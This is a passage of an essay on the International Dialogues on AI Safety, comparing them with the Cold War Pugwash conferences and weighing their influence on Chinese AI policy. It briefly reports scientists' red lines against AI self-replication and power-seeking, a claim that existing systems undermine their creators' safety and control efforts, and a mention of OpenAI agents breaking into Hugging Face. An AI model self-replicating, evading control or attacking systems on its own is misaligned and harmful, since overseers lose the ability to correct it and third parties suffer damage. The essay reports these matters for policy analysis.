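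The group set its red lines in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, the scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. They also agreed that AI systems should not greatly help people design weapons of mass destruction, and should not carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm. These lines can be hard to apply. For example, whether the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face crossed the last one depends on how much harm counts as serious.

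The scientists discussed enforcement in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. They wanted each country to have a safety authority that registered advanced models, and an international body to bring the authorities together. They also proposed early-warning thresholds, or levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to submit a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the model is very unlikely to do harm. In The New York Times' *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explained why they wanted such a plan by asking "who are you going to call?" if models began improving themselves in six months' time.

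The Shanghai meeting, from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception. The signatories declared that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS. They called for compulsory safety tests, global red lines that countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

The fifth group met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and shifted its focus from AI acting on its own to people misusing it. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in both languages. The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and,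 if necessary, a delayed release. A legal compact would make this binding. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. The signatories also proposed compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models.

### How much comes from Pugwash

The Beijing signatories wrote that in the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". They did not name Pugwash, and they gave governments as much credit as scientists. After the Venice meeting, Bengio told the journalist Meaghan Tobin that talks between American and Soviet scientists had helped bring about the coordination that averted a nuclear disaster. Gardels began his account of the meeting with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

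*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people planning such meetings, is the best evidence that organisers studied Pugwash closely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published it on 31 October 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement. Fynn Heide had helped develop the Ditchley meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

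Guest and colleagues looked for earlier meetings at which people from rival countries tried to reduce the danger from a powerful technology. They chose Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They relied most on Pugwash because it was the closest match and historians had written extensively about it. At Asilomar, by their count, only 12 of 139 participants came from countries that were not American allies. They cautioned that a case from decades ago might no longer apply, and also used handbooks on Track II talks, most of which concern armed conflicts.

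### What the organisers copied

| Feature | Pugwash in its early years | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Scientists came as individuals, but the Communist Party approved the Soviet delegation | Participants sign as individuals, with their employers usually listed |
| Discussion | Private | Private |
| Public statements | Varied: a press conference in Vienna, nothing from Lac Beauport | A signed statement after every meeting, in English and Chinese |
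| Repeated attendance | A core group met for years | Six people signed all of the first four statements |
| National groups | Yes, each paying for its own members' travel | None |
| Work between meetings | A Soviet–American study group on disarmament | No standing group, though the Safe AI Forum's staff do research and visit participants |
| Contact with officials | Some participants advised leaders, and Soviet officials attended the study group in 1967 | The scientists briefed senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai |

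IDAIS has kept a reasonably stable membership. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement. Six people signed all of the first four statements. They include two organisers, and only Yao is from a Chinese institution. A signature does not always mean attendance in person, since Geoffrey Hinton took part in the Venice meeting remotely.

IDAIS has no equivalent of the study group, and this may matter more than anything it copied. The study group's small, informal meetings let the Americans return to an argument about missile defence that had failed the first time. IDAIS meets every five to ten months and usually takes up a new subject. A Chinese scientist who left Venice unconvinced about early-warning thresholds would have had to wait ten months for the next meeting, which was about deception.

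Guest and colleagues recommended working groups mainly to break a deadlock during a meeting. They suggested choosing members who would talk easily with each other, and cited a proposal to put Indian and Pakistani submariners together. Contact between meetings has begun on a small scale. In March 2026 Heide took a delegation to Yao's college for a seminar on AI safety, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Regular meetings like this, with the same people and one subject, would be closer to the study group of the 1960s.

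Pugwash's national groups are harder to copy. The Soviet group's ties to the state helped Aleksandr Topchiev win approval for the study group, but they also let the Party instruct the Soviet group's delegates. IDAIS participants may be freer without national groups, but they have no established way to take proposals to their governments.

### Agreement in public or candour in private

The organisers of Pugwash thought the conferences could not work unless the discussions stayed private. Samm Sacks made a similar case for unofficial AI talks. Guest and colleagues recommended that participants be allowed to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. They also considered keeping some participants' names secret, since a scientist might suffer politically for meeting foreigners, but thought this could make a dialogue less credible.

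They argue for publishing something mainly because of what each country believes about the other. If American developers think that nobody in China cares about safety, they may decide they cannot take precautions, and Chinese developers may reason the same way about them. A statement signed by people from both countries makes that excuse harder to use. Paul Berg, who organised the Asilomar conference, had another reason for openness. He invited journalists because he thought people would otherwise see its recommendations as the work of a secretive group.

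In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a source when making policy. He named no policy, and he is one of the founders of IDAIS, but governments could not have used a private conversation this way.

IDAIS tries to have both by keeping the discussion private and publishing the conclusions. Drafting those conclusions takes up meeting time. At the two-day Beijing meeting, the scientists finished their statement on the first day, and in Venice they spent the first half of the event on it. People who have to agree on a text so quickly will tend to leave out whatever they disagree about.

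One such disagreement, over whether to release powerful models openly, came out elsewhere. Bengio has warned that doing so could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the Venice statement with him but publicly argued against him five months later. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but said openness makes their problems easier to find. The London statement comes closer to Bengio's position, and some Chinese scientists signed it even though China's companies publish almost all their models openly. Their signatures are better evidence of real agreement than signatures on a general warning about catastrophe, because the London proposal would restrict their own country's companies.

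The English version of the London statement and its official Chinese translation also define "non-state actors" differently. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacker working for a government would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, and American officials have accused China of using such hackers. The English text also says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, where the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The mismatch in the figures is probably a mistake, but the difference in definition would matter if governments ever based an agreement on the definition.

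### The harms the guide warned of

Guest and colleagues hoped dialogues would help influential people understand the risks and prepare the way for agreements between governments. But they thought a badly run meeting could do more harm than good in three ways.

A scientist who hears that AI could destroy civilisation might conclude mainly that AI will be very powerful and that his own country should build it first. The authors said they had repeatedly seen people react this way, at least for a while. They advised organisers to keep the discussion on safety and not to dwell on military uses, including cyberattacks, because people tend to see national security as a contest that only one side can win. The London meeting was largely about cyberattacks, but the scientists concentrated on attacks by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, which they could discuss without treating either government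 as the enemy.

Participants could also lose influence at home if critics accused them of helping an adversary or conducting their own foreign policy, as happened to some Americans at Pugwash. Guest and colleagues suggested inviting people from other countries so that the meeting would look less like a negotiation between Washington and Beijing, though they noted that most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies. IDAIS has included several Singaporeans, whose country has fairly good relations with both governments. The guide also recommended meeting on neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, but IDAIS has met twice in Britain, twice in China and once in Italy.

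The third danger was that participants would reveal how to build more powerful systems. The authors thought the extra risk was small, since researchers who wanted to share such ideas could publish them anyway, and those who did not would be especially careful in front of foreign rivals. This seems right for a three-day meeting that spends much of its time on a policy statement. The argument would be less reassuring for a long technical collaboration like the seismologists'.

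### Briefings in Beijing and Shanghai

IDAIS is one of many unofficial channels. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation, of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, so an idea can seldom be credited to IDAIS alone. A Chinese official interested in red lines may have heard of them through IDAIS, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, another meeting or a published paper.

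On the second day of the 2024 Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The Financial Times took the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. The scientists briefed officials again after the Shanghai meeting.

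Some Chinese officials heard the proposals soon after the scientists agreed on them. But the organisers did not name these officials, whose enthusiasm may have been politeness towards distinguished guests. No public document like Topchiev's letters to the Central Committee shows what the officials told their superiors.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The strongest case that the dialogues had an effect concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its supporters describe as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. It debuted in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party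 documents. Oliver Guest was also the lead author of the guide that recommended such dialogues, so he had some reason to look for good results, but the study's causal claims are cautious.

It identifies four notable figures in building the association: Yao, Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four had signed both 2024 IDAIS statements. Institutes led by Xue and Yao hosted the launch. The association also includes several institutions that have worked with IDAIS, among them the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, its partner for the Beijing meeting, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

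The text that the founders presented in Paris gives more direct evidence. In Venice the scientists had called for further "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. The English version of the Paris text includes a call for "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might endanger humanity. The wording is too close to be an accident. The Chinese version repeats the phrase about risks and red lines but mentions only early warning, not thresholds. Chinese officials were more likely to read this version, which lacks the wording most useful to a regulator.

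The association is much less likely to owe its existence to IDAIS. Fu Ying had helped to write principles for controllable AI by 2019, and Xue chaired the body that published similar principles in 2021, so IDAIS brought together people who were already worried. Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese institute mainly to the British summit of 2023, where China's delegates saw other governments founding their own. Chinese panellists became more receptive to the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, after Max Tegmark, who had signed the first IDAIS statement, raised it. The following month the Party leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute.

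By the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had institutes of this kind, and China would have wanted to join them in any case. According to the study, the Party's support probably came mostly from this wish to take part. IDAIS may have given the founders foreign contacts, some standing and a few ready-made phrases, which is roughly what the nuclear dialogues gave Zhu Guangya's arms control specialists.

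The resulting body, CnAISDA, was also modest when Singer and colleagues described it in June 2025. It appeared to have no separate staff or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its member institutions do. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

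### Similar words, uncertain causes

The evidence for other apparent effects is weaker. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This resembles the emergency preparedness the scientists proposed in Venice seven months earlier. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's founders may be influencing the leadership, and they may be right. But Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo that day, had not signed any IDAIS statement, and the Party had already listed AI with pandemics and cybersecurity as a public safety issue, for which warning systems and emergency plans are the usual response.

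The industry association that Chinese officials guide has published safety commitments from 17 AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Wei Kai, who chairs one of the association's working groups, signed the Shanghai statement. But the companies made their commitments before the Shanghai meeting, and Singer and colleagues see them as a domestic version of promises international companies made at a summit in Seoul.

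The London meeting took place less than a month before Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks, and its recommendations resemble Scott Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. But Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos ten days before the scientists met, so they and Bessent were probably both reacting to that announcement. Nobody has produced a memo or recollection connecting the scientists' statement to the American agenda.

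IDAIS's published accounts describe two briefings for serving Chinese officials and none for serving American ones, although individual scientists may well have talked to US officials privately. No American at the IDAIS meetings is known to have had the kind of access that let Jerome Wiesner brief the president after a Pugwash conference. At the summit where CnAISDA first appeared, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". By June of that year, the US government had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.
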